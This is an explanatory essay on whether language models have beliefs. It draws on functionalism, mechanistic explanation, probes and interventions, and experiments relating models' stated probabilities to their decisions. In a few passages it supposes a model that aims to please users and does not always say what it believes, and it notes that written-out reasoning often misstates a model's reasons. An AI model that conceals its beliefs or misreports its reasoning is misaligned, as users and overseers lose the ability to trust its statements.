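# Functional and mechanistic explanations of belief and learning in neural networks

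## What are functional and mechanistic explanations?

A functional explanation accounts for what a system does by the causal role of its internal states, that is, what causes a state, what it combines with and what it leads to. A mechanistic explanation accounts for the same behaviour by the system's parts, what each part does and how they are organised to produce it. People give functional explanations every day when they explain someone's actions by their beliefs and wishes. A physiologist who traces a movement to nerves and muscles gives a mechanistic one. Researchers now give both kinds of explanation for language models, the neural networks behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

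Suppose a user tells a chat assistant that it is Saturday and that, according to a notice in a bakery's window, the owner will be back and the shop will reopen on Monday. The user asks whether the bakery is open, and the assistant answers "closed".

One explanation is that the model takes it to be true that the bakery reopens on Monday. The notice caused this state, which combined with the information that today is Saturday and, given the question, led to the answer. The explanation doesn't depend on what the state consists of, but anyone can check its consequences. If the notice had given Friday instead, the answer should have been different. If the user then asks where to buy bread this morning, the model should suggest another shop.

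Another explanation starts from arithmetic. The network converts the text into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. Some component carries information from the word "Monday" to a later place in the text, a component further up relates it to "Saturday", and the last layers raise the score of "closed" above that of "open". (These steps are as invented as the bakery. A real account would identify the components and show by experiment that the answer depends on them.)

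Both explanations can be true of the same answer. The functional one relies on belief, which philosophers call a propositional attitude, meaning a stance towards a proposition (something that can be true or false). Wanting and supposing are other examples. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (David Chalmers, 2025) argues that an interpreter needs to know the attitude as well as the proposition. A model that believes the bakery is closed should send the user elsewhere, but a model that only supposes this to work out what would follow need not. Philosophers disagree about what a state must do to count as a belief, so "has taken it to be true" is a placeholder for now.

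Chalmers also distinguishes behavioural interpretability, which works from a system's inputs and outputs, from mechanistic interpretability, which explains what the system does by its internal mechanisms. Either approach can produce explanations in terms of belief. For instance, in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) infer a single number from some of a model's answers, treat it as a degree of belief and use it to predict the other answers, without examining the network's internals.

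### Breaking a capacity into simpler ones

The philosopher Robert Cummins, in *Functional Analysis* (1975), set out how citing what a state does can explain behaviour, even though it can look like mere redescription. He begins with dispositions, such as sugar's tendency to dissolve in water. To say that an object has a disposition is to claim that it would behave in a regular way under certain conditions, and that regularity needs an explanation.

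Some explanations rely on general laws. For example, certain objects rise when released under water because they are less dense than water. By Archimedes' principle, the upward force on them exceeds their weight, so by the laws of motion they move upward. Cummins calls this subsumption. His alternative is analysis, in which the theorist breaks a capacity into simpler capacities and shows that exercising them in an organised way amounts to exercising the whole. For example, an assembly line can make a product because each worker or machine can do one task and the tasks are done in a certain order.

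On Cummins's definition, a component x functions as a φ in a system s, relative to an analysis of s's capacity to do ψ, when x is capable of φ-ing in s and the analysis adequately accounts for the capacity to do ψ partly by appeal to that fact. A component's function therefore depends on which capacity the analysis explains. "The heart functions as a pump" sounds right because everyone has in mind how the circulatory system transports food, oxygen and wastes, and pumping helps to explain that. Cummins notes that if a psychologist found some response that depended on the heart's regular thump, it would not sound odd to call the heart a noise-maker.

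For Cummins, analysing a capacity into other capacities is more interesting when they are much simpler than the original, when they differ from it in kind, and when more of the explanation depends on how they are organised. Tracing the throbbing sound of the circulation to a throbbing heart explains almost nothing. By the same test, so does tracing the answer "closed" to a capacity for answering questions about bakeries. An analysis into capacities to register a statement, retain it, combine it with others and use it in a reply has a better chance of explaining the answer.

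A system's material matters less when its organisation explains more of what it does. Cummins finds it plausible that a person and a machine solve a problem for substantially the same reason, but implausible that a bell and a synthesizer make similar sounds for the same reason. Different mechanisms can fill the same functional role, which philosophers call multiple realisation. This is the main reason one might hope to explain what neural networks do by their beliefs, as we do with people.

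### Parts, activities and organisation

A functional analysis need not mention a system's parts. In Cummins's example, a cook who knows nothing about cooking bakes a cake by following a recipe. The recipe divides the baking into steps such as stirring and pouring, but the whole cook performs each step.

Mechanistic explanation requires parts. Many philosophers of science start from the definition of mechanisms in *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. The paper's worked example is the sodium channel, a protein in the membrane of a nerve cell. At rest, the inside of the cell is electrically negative. When a positive change in voltage spreads along the membrane, it repels the positive charges on a spiral stretch of the protein, and the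 spiral turns and opens a pore. Another stretch of the protein bends into the pore and makes it selective for sodium, and sodium ions flow in until the inside of the cell is positive.

Each step in this example produces the next. Machamer and colleagues require this continuity from beginning to end. In a diagram of the form A → B → C, every arrow must stand for a specific activity, and an arrow whose activity is unknown marks a gap in the explanation. They add that mechanisms nest. The channel is a component in the mechanism that changes the cell's voltage, and that mechanism is a component in the one by which one nerve cell signals to another. Each field stops at components that it treats as unproblematic for its purposes; molecular biologists, for example, seldom go down to the level of quantum physics.

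Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, recommend that researchers study trained networks in the same way, by splitting a behaviour into sub-functions (decomposition) and then assigning each sub-function to a part that carries it out (localisation). They give the example of CLIP, a network that learned to match images with text. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Researchers could tell from CLIP's behaviour alone that the label mattered, but they learned why when they found units inside CLIP that respond to both images and text. This finding also let them predict how CLIP would treat other labelled objects.

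It is less clear what counts as a part in a neural network than in a cell. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) doubt that there is a single correct way to divide a network into parts. They also observe that neurons and other ready-made units often don't correspond to meaningful roles, so researchers look for patterns spread over many units.

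Functional and mechanistic explanations overlap. For Machamer and colleagues, a function is the role that an entity or activity plays in a mechanism, so a mechanistic explanation contains functional claims. A functional explanation doesn't have to describe the mechanism's parts, and philosophers disagree about whether leaving them out makes it incomplete.

### Three meanings of "function"

So far "function" has meant causal role. The word has two other common uses, and arguments about language models slide easily between them.

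A thing's purpose is what it is for, and it comes from designers, users or a history of selection. Cummins sets purpose aside because brains have no designer and because a complex computer's real function may differ from its intended one. What a structure does can also fail to explain why it is there. In fresh water, the contractile vacuole, a small organ in single-celled animals, expels excess water and keeps the animal from bursting. Marine species have it too, although they face the opposite problem, and the explanation of its presence is almost certainly the same in both. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* (1993) accepts that functional analysis aims to explain present capacities and not why a structure is there, but defends the structure's history as a useful constraint on which functions to ascribe to it.

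The obvious candidate for a language model's purpose is its training objective, which is to predict the next piece of text. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this objective alone can explain. GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17 per cent when it was 29. The objective rewards probable text, and GPT-4 presumably did better on 30 because "30" is more common than "29" in ordinary text.

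In the remaining, mathematical use, a function is a mapping from inputs to outputs, as addition maps 3 and 4 to 7. Egan (2017), in *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms*, defends explanations that use functions in this sense and explicitly distinguishes them from Cummins's functional analysis. One of her examples is a brainstem network that holds the eyes still between movements. The network integrates brief signals of eye velocity, adding them up into a lasting record of eye position.

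A language model has a function in all three senses. Its developers trained it to predict text, it computes a mapping from strings of text to probabilities, and its internal states have causes and effects. The common argument that such a model has no beliefs because it only predicts the next word needs a further step, since its premise is about purpose and its conclusion is about causal role. This step is hard to supply because, as Ku and colleagues point out, predicting text accurately requires implicit inferences about the events the text describes.

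### Marr's three levels

Much of the literature sorts explanations by three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982. The computational level specifies what a system computes and why, the algorithmic level specifies the representations and procedure it uses, and the implementation level specifies the material that carries them out. Marr used a cash register as an example. At the computational level, it adds, and addition is the right operation partly because the order in which a customer hands over the goods should not affect the bill. At the algorithmic level, it may use Arabic numerals and carry digits from column to column. At the implementation level, the machine uses wires and transistors, while a child may follow the same procedure with a pencil.

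A functional explanation describes causal roles, which belong at Marr's algorithmic level, below the top level. The top level covers two other kinds of function, the mathematical mapping (what is computed) and its purpose (why). For example, a child who adds by carrying and one who counts up on her fingers are alike at the top level. But only the first child's method includes a carried 1, which arises when a column exceeds nine and is added to the digits of the next column. Like the carried 1, a belief stands between input and output. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a proposal for assessing consciousness in AI, likewise matches what it calls the "computational functional" level to Marr's algorithmic level and leaves the top level for input-output behaviour.

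"Mechanistic" also doesn't simply mean the bottom level, implementation, though usage differs. Ku and colleagues place circuits, groups of network components that carry out a step together, at the implementation level, alongside nerve circuits in the brain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, reserve that level for matrix multiplication and the chips that perform it, and they hold that a faithful explanation of a network has to match its algorithm. Their placement seems better for networks. Researchers with access to a model already know every number in it and still find it puzzling, so what they lack must be at a higher level. A functional and a mechanistic explanation can therefore both be at the algorithmic level and differ only in whether they identify the parts.

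### Inside a language model

Most large language models today are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. It gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers, often thousands long, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers.

Each layer adds to the vector at a position rather than replacing it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. If h is the vector entering a layer, the layer usually computes h′ = h + a, where a is information from the text up to that point, and then h″ = h′ + m, where m is the output of a small network that works on that position alone. What an early layer adds therefore remains available to later layers unless something cancels it.

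Attention heads supply the term a. At each position, a head assigns a share to that position and to each earlier one, with the shares adding up to one. It then brings in a mixture of their contents in those proportions. In the bakery example, a head operating near the end of the question might give "Monday" a large share. After the last layer, the model turns the final position's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

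A network's computation involves two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. The weights determine how each head and each small network transforms its input. They are set during training and are the same in every conversation. The activations, which include the running vectors, are computed afresh for each input. Programmers decide how many layers and heads there are, but what each head does is learned in training. Kästner and Crook stress that this learned structure is what needs explaining.

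### Learning, and stored and active belief

"Learning" in such a model refers to two processes. In training, a procedure compares the model's prediction of the next token with the actual token and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and it repeats this a very large number of times. The model can use what it learns this way in any later conversation. In the second process, which researchers call in-context learning, text such as the notice in the bakery window changes the model's activations, and therefore its answers, without changing its weights. This effect lasts only for that conversation, and the next one starts without the notice.

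A model can also reach the same prediction from different kinds of information in a prompt. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) compares a list of observed outcomes, a summary of them and a directly stated rate. Its central point is that a shared prediction does not determine how the model will respond to new evidence. A functional explanation must also cover that response, because it is part of the state's causal role.

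Philosophers also distinguish between occurrent belief, which is active at the moment, and dispositional belief, which a person has without thinking of it. Someone asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France. Chalmers suggests that in a neural network, activations would carry occurrent attitudes and weights would carry dispositional ones. This works well for facts learned in training but less well for facts given in a prompt. The activations produced by a word in the prompt, such as "Monday", stay available to later positions even while the conversation is about something else, so activations might carry dispositional beliefs too. Smolin and Wilder also ask whether the belief belongs to the base model or to one instance of it together with its prompt.

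Researchers look for such states mainly with probes and interventions. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a network's activations. In an intervention, researchers change an internal state, for example by switching off a component or replacing its activations with those from another input, and observe what else changes.

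## What must a state do to count as a belief?

If a probe shows that a network's activations differ between true and false statements, whether the network has beliefs still depends on what a state must do to count as a belief. Most answers in philosophy are forms of functionalism, the view that a state is a belief, a desire or a pain because of its role in a larger system. Functionalists disagree about what belief's role includes and about where to look for a description of it. Researchers can test for some of the proposed roles using behaviour alone, but for others they have to examine the network's internals.

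### Lewis's method

In 1972 the philosopher David Lewis proposed taking the role from common sense. Everyone knows many platitudes about beliefs and desires, for example that people tend to believe what they see and to do what they think will get them what they want. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Lewis turned these platitudes into Ramsey sentences, which describe mental states by their roles without using any mental words, and then looked for the states that fill those roles.

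A toy version needs only one belief, one desire and one action. Ana has run out of bread and walks to the bakery, where a notice in the window announces that it is closed. Common sense explains what she does next roughly as follows:

1. The notice causes Ana to believe that the bakery is closed.
2. The empty bread bin at home causes her to want bread.
3. The belief and the desire together cause her to walk on to the supermarket, and neither would do so alone.

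The next step is to replace the mental terms with variables, x for the belief and y for the desire. The theory then says that there are states x and y in Ana such that the notice causes x, the empty bin causes y, and x and y together, but neither alone, cause her to walk to the supermarket. This is called the theory's Ramsey sentence. If the original theory is written as T(belief, desire), its Ramsey sentence is ∃x∃y T(x, y). It mentions a notice, a bin, a walk and some causal relations, but nothing mental.

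The last step is to search for states that make the sentence true. If a neuroscientist finds that one pattern of firing in Ana's brain plays the role the sentence describes for x, and another plays the role it describes for y, then the first is her belief and the second is her desire. Other states might play the same roles in a creature with a different brain or in a machine.

The method also avoids circular definitions. What Ana does depends on her beliefs and desires together, so neither can be defined by its effects on her behavior without mentioning the other. Because Lewis replaces both terms at once, he can define them together by their relations to things outside the mind.

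Three claims are far too few, because the activity in Ana's retina as she stands at the window also satisfies everything the sentence requires of x. Further platitudes rule out the retinal activity. The belief lasts after she has looked away, a neighbour's phone call could also have produced it, and it would have led her to come back another day if she had wanted to speak to the baker. Lewis expected common sense to be wrong in places, so he allowed a state to count as a belief if it satisfied most of the platitudes.

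Since x and y are internal causes, behaviour gives only indirect evidence of them. In a language model, researchers could replace the activations the notice produces and see whether the answers to many different questions change accordingly. The desire, y, is harder to find. In the bakery conversation, it might be something the user's question sets up, or a trained tendency to be helpful. If nothing in the model fills the role of y, nothing fills the role of x either, because the Ramsey sentence requires both.

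Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini avoid this difficulty by considering language agents, programs that give a language model a written memory and have it make plans. Their main example is a simulated village, built by Park and colleagues in 2023, in which every agent keeps a text record of its observations and goals. One agent, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident and asked what activities they would like. The designers meant the written entries to work the way beliefs and desires work in folk psychology, so Lewis's functionalism implies almost directly that such agents have both. This seems right, but the entries play that role because of the surrounding program, so the argument doesn't apply to a language model that answers questions without one.

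### Taking the role from science

Hilary Putnam's functionalism, which predates Lewis's, identified a creature's mental states with the states of a Turing machine that describes its cognition. A Turing machine is an idealised computer governed by a table that gives an output and a next state for each combination of state and input. Each state is defined entirely by what the table lists for it.

Psychofunctionalists define belief's role using the empirical science of human minds. If psychologists established that people accept every statement as soon as they understand it and need a further step to reject it, that sequence would be part of belief's role, although no platitude mentions it. A network without that sequence would then lack beliefs. Researchers would need a mature theory of human belief and a detailed account of the network to apply this standard.

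Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini allow that a psychofunctionalist may deny that artificial systems have beliefs, because such systems differ so much internally from people. Critics call this chauvinism. Chalmers points out that the same reasoning could exclude Martians who seem to believe things, and he doubts that the word "belief" is so closely tied to human beings. Whether a network qualifies depends largely on how finely the psychologist describes the role of belief. Many networks may qualify if the role is only to store information, retrieve it and combine it with other information, but few will if it includes the timing and typical errors of human memory.

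### Dispositions and interpretation

Dispositionalists identify a belief with a set of tendencies. On Robert Stalnaker's version, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Ana counts as believing that the bakery is closed because the things she is disposed to do, such as walking to the supermarket or ringing a friend for bread, would satisfy her desires if it were closed.

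Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use the term "narrow dispositionalism" for the view that having a belief consists only in having dispositions to act and to enter other mental states. Eric Schwitzgebel's wider version adds dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as feeling surprised when the door opens at a bakery one believes is closed. He considers a system with only some of these dispositions a borderline believer. Chalmers similarly suggests that a model whose verdict on a question depends on the wording may have no stable belief on the matter, only something relative to the context.

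For interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways that an interpreter can explain as rational given those beliefs and desires. A thermometer could pass a loose version of this test, so Dennett adds that the explanation must be better than one that treats the system as a physical object or an artefact.

Neither Davidson nor Dennett requires the interpreter to look inside the system being interpreted, but Lewis's 1974 version of the problem allows it. Lewis imagined someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means, whereas Davidson's interpreter would have only Karl's behaviour. Chalmers adds a third version for AI systems, in which the interpreter starts from the computational facts, including a network's weights, activations and inputs, together with relevant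 facts about its surroundings. Nobody has all the facts about a person's brain, so Lewis's task is imaginary for people, but researchers have nearly all the facts about a network.

One reason to try interpretationism on chatbots is that they sometimes seem to refer to new things in what they write. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) raises this as a problem for a view it first defends, that models pass on information as photocopiers do, so that even their new sentences inherit their meaning from human text. A system with its own beliefs and intentions could refer to new things, but it is hard to see how a photocopier could.

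Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine whether models' behaviour is organised enough for such explanations. They argue that a system that only produces text can still act in many ways, since people do a great deal by text alone. Coding agents now break a task into steps, write and test programs, and change their approach when something fails. It is natural to describe this behaviour in terms of beliefs about the code and a desire to meet the user's specification. However, users set these agents' goals, most sessions start without memory of the last, and the stages of training and instruction may produce a mix of tendencies that don't come from a single set of desires.

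Goldstein and Levinstein worry more about instability. A small change in a prompt can change a model's behaviour a good deal, which makes it hard to see the behaviour as serving one goal. They consider two replies. Each conversation might create a separate agent with its own beliefs, or the model might have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and not always say what it believes. The second reply is a problem for interpretationists, who have only behaviour to go on. If any awkward answer can count as insincere, almost any interpretation will fit. Evidence from inside the model could help to tell a lie from a change of mind, but an interpretationist who used it would no longer be relying on behaviour alone.

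### When is an internal state a representation?

Representationalists require more of a system's internal states. They hold that to believe the bakery is closed, a system must have an internal state that represents the bakery as closed and has the right effects. On Jerry Fodor's account, a psychological theory is about beliefs and desires if the states it describes can be true or false (or, for desires, satisfied or not), if they have causal powers, and if the generalisations of common-sense psychology are largely true of them. The last condition relies on the same platitudes as Lewis's account, but Fodor also requires a belief to be a particular internal item with a content.

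Fred Dretske based representation on information. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain his view, a state carries the information that something is so if, given the state and certain background conditions, it is certain to be so. But a state that guarantees the truth of its content can never be wrong, so Dretske had to explain how error is possible. His solution was that a mental state represents the information it carries at the end of a learning period. After that period, the same state can occur when its content is false.

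Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, draws on this tradition to set conditions that researchers can test. She asks when a probe has found a representation of some linguistic property of a model's input, such as whether a noun is plural, and gives three conditions:

- **Information:** the pattern of activations carries information about the property.
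- **Use:** the model uses the pattern in the right way to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the pattern could, in principle, misrepresent the property.

The standard measure for the first condition is mutual information, which Yetman (2025) uses in *Representation in large language models*. It is defined as I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. Suppose that half the nouns in a test are singular and half are plural, and that a state with two values correctly indicates which a noun is 90 per cent of the time for both kinds. The uncertainty about whether a noun is singular or plural is one bit before the state is known and about 0.47 bits afterwards, so the state carries about 0.53 bits of information.

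However, a network's activations can carry information that the network never uses. Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate this with a network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. A powerful probe could recover the list of moves from the network's activations, learn the rules of the game and work out the position on the board, even if the network never did so. Requiring that the network use the information rules out such cases. This requirement is straightforward to test for grammatical number. After the word "People", a model should favour "are" over "is". If researchers edit the activations from plural to singular and the preference reverses, the model was using them to keep track of number.

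Philosophers agree less about the third condition, the possibility of error. Chalmers thinks that it doesn't help to settle what a state represents and is better seen as a test that any theory of representation should pass. Yetman leaves it out of his conditions, which require that using the information enables robust behaviour, meaning behaviour that small changes in the circumstances don't disturb. He doesn't require the behaviour to succeed, since a traveller who consistently holds a map upside down will reliably get lost but still has a map.

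A state can meet all these conditions without being a belief, because a model can also represent what it only supposes. Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that language models have representations, but leave open whether those representations guide behaviour stably enough to be beliefs. They think representationalists will find this question easier to settle than interpretationists will, because researchers can examine everything inside a model.

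### Four conditions for a belief in a language model

One good way to find out what a person believes without examining their brain is to pay them for accurate forecasts. Suppose someone announces a probability x of rain and receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it rains and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. If her real degree of belief is p, her expected payment is p(1 − (1 − x)²) + (1 − p)(1 − x²). The slope of this expression with respect to x is 2(p − x), so she expects to earn the most by announcing x = p.

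*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) points out that this doesn't work with a model, which can't receive the money and may not care about it. The paper also argues that a model's behaviour is too limited to reveal its beliefs, though coding agents have since weakened that argument. Its other reason for looking inside a model still holds, which is that researchers can read and change a model's internal states far more precisely than a person's. The paper proposes four conditions that such a state should meet, each to some degree, to count as a belief.

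To count as a belief, a state should be **accurate**, meaning that what a probe reads from it is mostly true where the model ought to know the answer. A state passes if the probe labels "Paris is the capital of France" true and "Penguins can fly" false, and does as well on other settled facts. As an example of failure, Herrmann and Levinstein cite their earlier tests of a published probe, whose accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent once the test included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

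The accuracy condition resembles Davidson's principle of charity, by which an interpreter starts by assuming that a speaker is mostly right about obvious things. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring beliefs to be reasonable rather than accurate, which would be fairer to a model with misleading training data, but they rejected this because reasonableness is harder to test and explains less of a model's success. However, accuracy on settled facts can't distinguish truth from properties that correlate with it, such as being easy to verify online.

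To count as a belief, a state should be coherent. The values read from it should follow the rules of logic and probability, and rewording a sentence shouldn't change its value. For example, "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same value, and if a sentence gets a high value, its negation should get a low one. Researchers can test this without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer should be certain that it is either even or odd. Coherence alone is too weak, though, because a state that tracked what is true in some other possible world would also be coherent.

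**Uniformity** means that the same method of reading the state should work for every subject. A truth direction found with sentences about cities passes if it also separates true from false sentences about plants. A direction fails if it works for numbers but not for cities, or if it points the opposite way when the subject changes.

Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this condition is pragmatic. A state that meets it is useful to researchers because they could use it to read off beliefs on questions whose answers they don't know. Lewis's platitudes don't require uniformity, and two of Ana's beliefs could have the right causes and effects even if her brain stored them in quite different ways. A network that fails on uniformity may therefore lack a single state that represents truth and still have beliefs. Failing the next condition would count much more heavily against its having beliefs.

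**Use.** The model should use the state as one uses a belief. Suppose it has to advise someone who is going out in the rain with a choice of an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. It recommends the umbrella. Researchers then push its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, and it recommends the newspaper, which at least gives some protection. The state passes, because the advice gets worse in just the way a false belief would make it worse. If the advice stays the same, or the model begins to produce nonsense, there is no such evidence. (The case is invented, but researchers can carry out interventions of this kind.)

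Whether a model uses a state as a belief is harder to test than whether it uses grammatical number, because the effects of a belief depend on everything else in the system. An honest model and a deceitful one would both benefit from true beliefs but would use them in opposite ways. Herrmann and Levinstein note that nobody has a good overall description of how a language model produces its output, so there is no comprehensive test for use.

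None of the four conditions covers how beliefs change over time. On the standard Bayesian view, someone with degrees of belief P₀ who learns E and nothing more should move to P₁ = P₀(· | E), so that her new confidence in any claim is her old confidence in it given E. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a model's beliefs must follow such a rule within a conversation. This omission matters for any account of learning, because a state that passed all four tests but never responded to evidence would lack a large part of what beliefs do.

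### Why active concepts are not enough

Researchers can already use sparse autoencoders to list many of the concepts active in a model at a given moment. These small networks re-describe the model's activations using a very large set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. In a 2024 study of the model Claude 3 Sonnet, one unit responded to text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers increased that unit's activation, the model kept mentioning the bridge.

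Chalmers thinks such a list leaves out too much. If the concepts of killing and of humans are both active, the model may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. He calls the attempt to recover whole propositions, together with the model's attitude to each, propositional interpretability. Feng and colleagues built probes that recover some propositions, such as that Greg lives in Italy, by finding names and countries in a model's activations and then testing which belong together. Attitudes such as goals are harder to recover, since these methods look for what a model takes to be true.

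Belief and desire may not be the best categories for machines, and many people deny that machines have minds at all. Chalmers therefore allows for generalised propositional attitudes, which need not be mental states or have sentence-like contents. A mouse's map-like representation of a place would count, as would a thermostat's registering that the room is at 60 degrees and aiming for 70. This makes it much easier to grant that AI systems have attitudes, but granting it is less informative. Such an attribution is still interesting if it supports many predictions, but for a thermostat it supports very few.

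His long-term goal is a thought log, a running record of a system's attitudes. A short sample log for a chess program lists the goal of winning, a judgement with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move itself. A complete log may be impossible, because anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for any q, and so has infinitely many beliefs. The log could instead record only active judgements, or only the most important attitudes.

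Chalmers also imagines logs that link each attitude to the earlier attitudes that were reasons for it and note the mechanism responsible. Such a log would provide both a functional and a mechanistic explanation. The reasoning a model writes out before it answers already looks a little like a thought log, but it often misstates the model's reasons and leaves out much of what matters.

The accounts ask for different evidence, and a current model comes closer to satisfying some than others:

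| Account | What believing something takes | Could a current model satisfy it? | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis's functionalism | States that fill the common-sense roles of belief and desire | Probably, in agents with written memories and goals; open for a model alone | Interventions on internal states, with effects on many answers and actions |
| Psychofunctionalism | A state with the role that human psychology gives to belief | Unlikely if the role includes much human detail | A mature theory of human belief, and matching processes in the network |
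| Narrow dispositionalism | Dispositions to act and reason as if the thing were true | Plausibly, in agents; in chatbots it depends on stability | Behaviour across many situations and wordings |
| Schwitzgebel's dispositionalism | The same dispositions, and dispositions to conscious experience | As a borderline case at most, unless models are conscious | Behaviour, and evidence about consciousness |
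| Interpretationism | Behaviour that beliefs and desires explain better than rival accounts do | Plausibly, in agents; in chatbots it depends on stability | Behaviour, and a comparison with simpler explanations |
| Representationalism | An internal representation with the causal role of belief | The representation, probably; its role is open | Probes and interventions |
| Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions | An accurate, coherent, uniform state that the model uses | Open, with some weak evidence against uniformity | Probes across subjects and logical forms, and interventions |
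| Chalmers's generalised attitudes | A belief-like state, which need not be mental | Yes, at least in simple forms | Computational facts, and sometimes facts about the surroundings |

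## How far can behaviour alone support an explanation by belief?

A doctor who thinks a patient probably has kidney disease should order a test, accept a bet on the diagnosis at good odds and give a high probability when asked. An explanation by belief attributes all of this to one state, so an observer should be able to predict some of the doctor's responses from the others. Smolin and Wilder tested nine language models in this way. For an interpretationist, good predictions of this kind come close to settling whether a model has beliefs. Anyone who thinks beliefs are internal causes will also ask what else could have produced the same responses.

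### One number behind sixteen answers

The experiment has 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical domain, each case is a patient's profile from a US national health survey, and the unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. The second domain is Werewolf, a party game in which most players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. Each case is the transcript of a game up to some point, and the unknown is whether a certain player is a werewolf. In the third domain, the model reads about two versions of a survey experiment and has to judge whether the first produced a higher average response than the second.

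Smolin and Wilder asked each model 16 questions about each case. Three ask how likely the unknown is, one as a number, one on a five-point verbal scale and one as a choice between ranges. The other 13 ask for a decision, such as whether to screen a patient. One of these asks only for the decision. Four give a threshold, such as screening if the probability of disease is at least 20 per cent. Four offer a bet, and four specify how much worse it is to miss a sick patient than to screen a healthy one.

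The last three framings use equivalent figures. A bet that wins r points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise is worth taking when pr > 1 − p, or when the probability p of disease is above 1/(r + 1). A bet that wins four points therefore calls for the same decision as a threshold of 20 per cent, as does treating a missed case as four times as bad as a needless test.

Smolin and Wilder use some of a model's answers about a case to infer its degree of belief, a number z between 0 and 1. Without further restrictions, predicting the other answers from z would prove very little, since a single number with enough decimal places can encode any list of 16 answers. They therefore require the link between z and each answer to be monotone, meaning that as z rises, the model must become steadily more likely to screen the patient or accept the bet. This rules out arbitrary codes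 that couldn't be degrees of belief, such as one where the model accepts a bet at 0.61, refuses it at 0.62 and accepts it again at 0.63.

To predict answers in a framing that the equation has not been fitted to, they use

logit Pr(a = 1) = α + β[logit z − logit τ]

Here a = 1 means the model acts, τ is the threshold that the question implies, and logit p is the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). α is the model's general readiness to act, and β determines how sharply its choice depends on the gap between belief and threshold.

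Suppose, with invented figures, that α = 0, β = 2 and z = 0.6. The odds for z are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A threshold of 1/3 has odds of 0.5, so the odds for z are three times as high. Because β is 2, the equation squares this ratio, which gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of acting and a probability of 0.9. A threshold of 3/4 has odds of 3. The ratio is then one half, its square is one quarter, and the model acts with probability 0.2. (The thresholds in the experiment itself ran only from 5 to 33.3 per cent.)

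In the main test, which fits separate parameters for each question, Smolin and Wilder predicted the 13 decisions from the three likelihood answers, and the likelihood answers from the decisions. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variance in the answers. The predictions were much less accurate for less capable models. Allowing a second hidden number or more flexible curves made almost no difference, so one number seems to capture most of what a model's answers about a case have in common.

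The tests of transfer are more demanding. Smolin and Wilder fitted the equation to two framings and predicted the third, then did the same with domains, and finally combined the two tests. In the combined test, they might predict bets about kidney disease after fitting the equation only to thresholds and costs in the other two domains. They still used the model's other answers about each patient to infer z. For the most capable models, the predictions separated acting from not acting almost perfectly and explained roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variance. For weaker models, the predictions were much less accurate than in the main test.

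Weak models also follow the stated thresholds less closely. The strongest of three models that Smolin and Wilder plot, GPT-5.6 Terra, switched to acting at a value of z close to the threshold in the question. The smallest, Gemma 3 4B, switched much further from the threshold, and weaker models often required a higher probability when the question was framed as a bet. A weak model's answers can therefore vary with a common quantity even though the model doesn't apply the stated rule to it. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers together, so asking such a model for a probability is a good way to measure z.

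### When stated confidence and action diverge

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) found in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* that models' actions fit their confidence badly. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on questions about future events from the forecasting site Metaculus. They measured each model's confidence either by asking for a probability or from the probabilities it gave to the answers "T" and "F". They then asked the model to bet on the same events at the market's odds, in line with its own beliefs. At most 79 per cent of any model's bets were on the side its measured confidence favoured, and the GPT models often bet against that side in a majority of cases.

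Inability to work out a bet can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet perfectly on a fair coin. The market's odds don't easily explain it either. A model might reasonably move its estimate towards the market's price, but if it comes down from 70 per cent to 60 because the market is at 50, it should still bet on yes.

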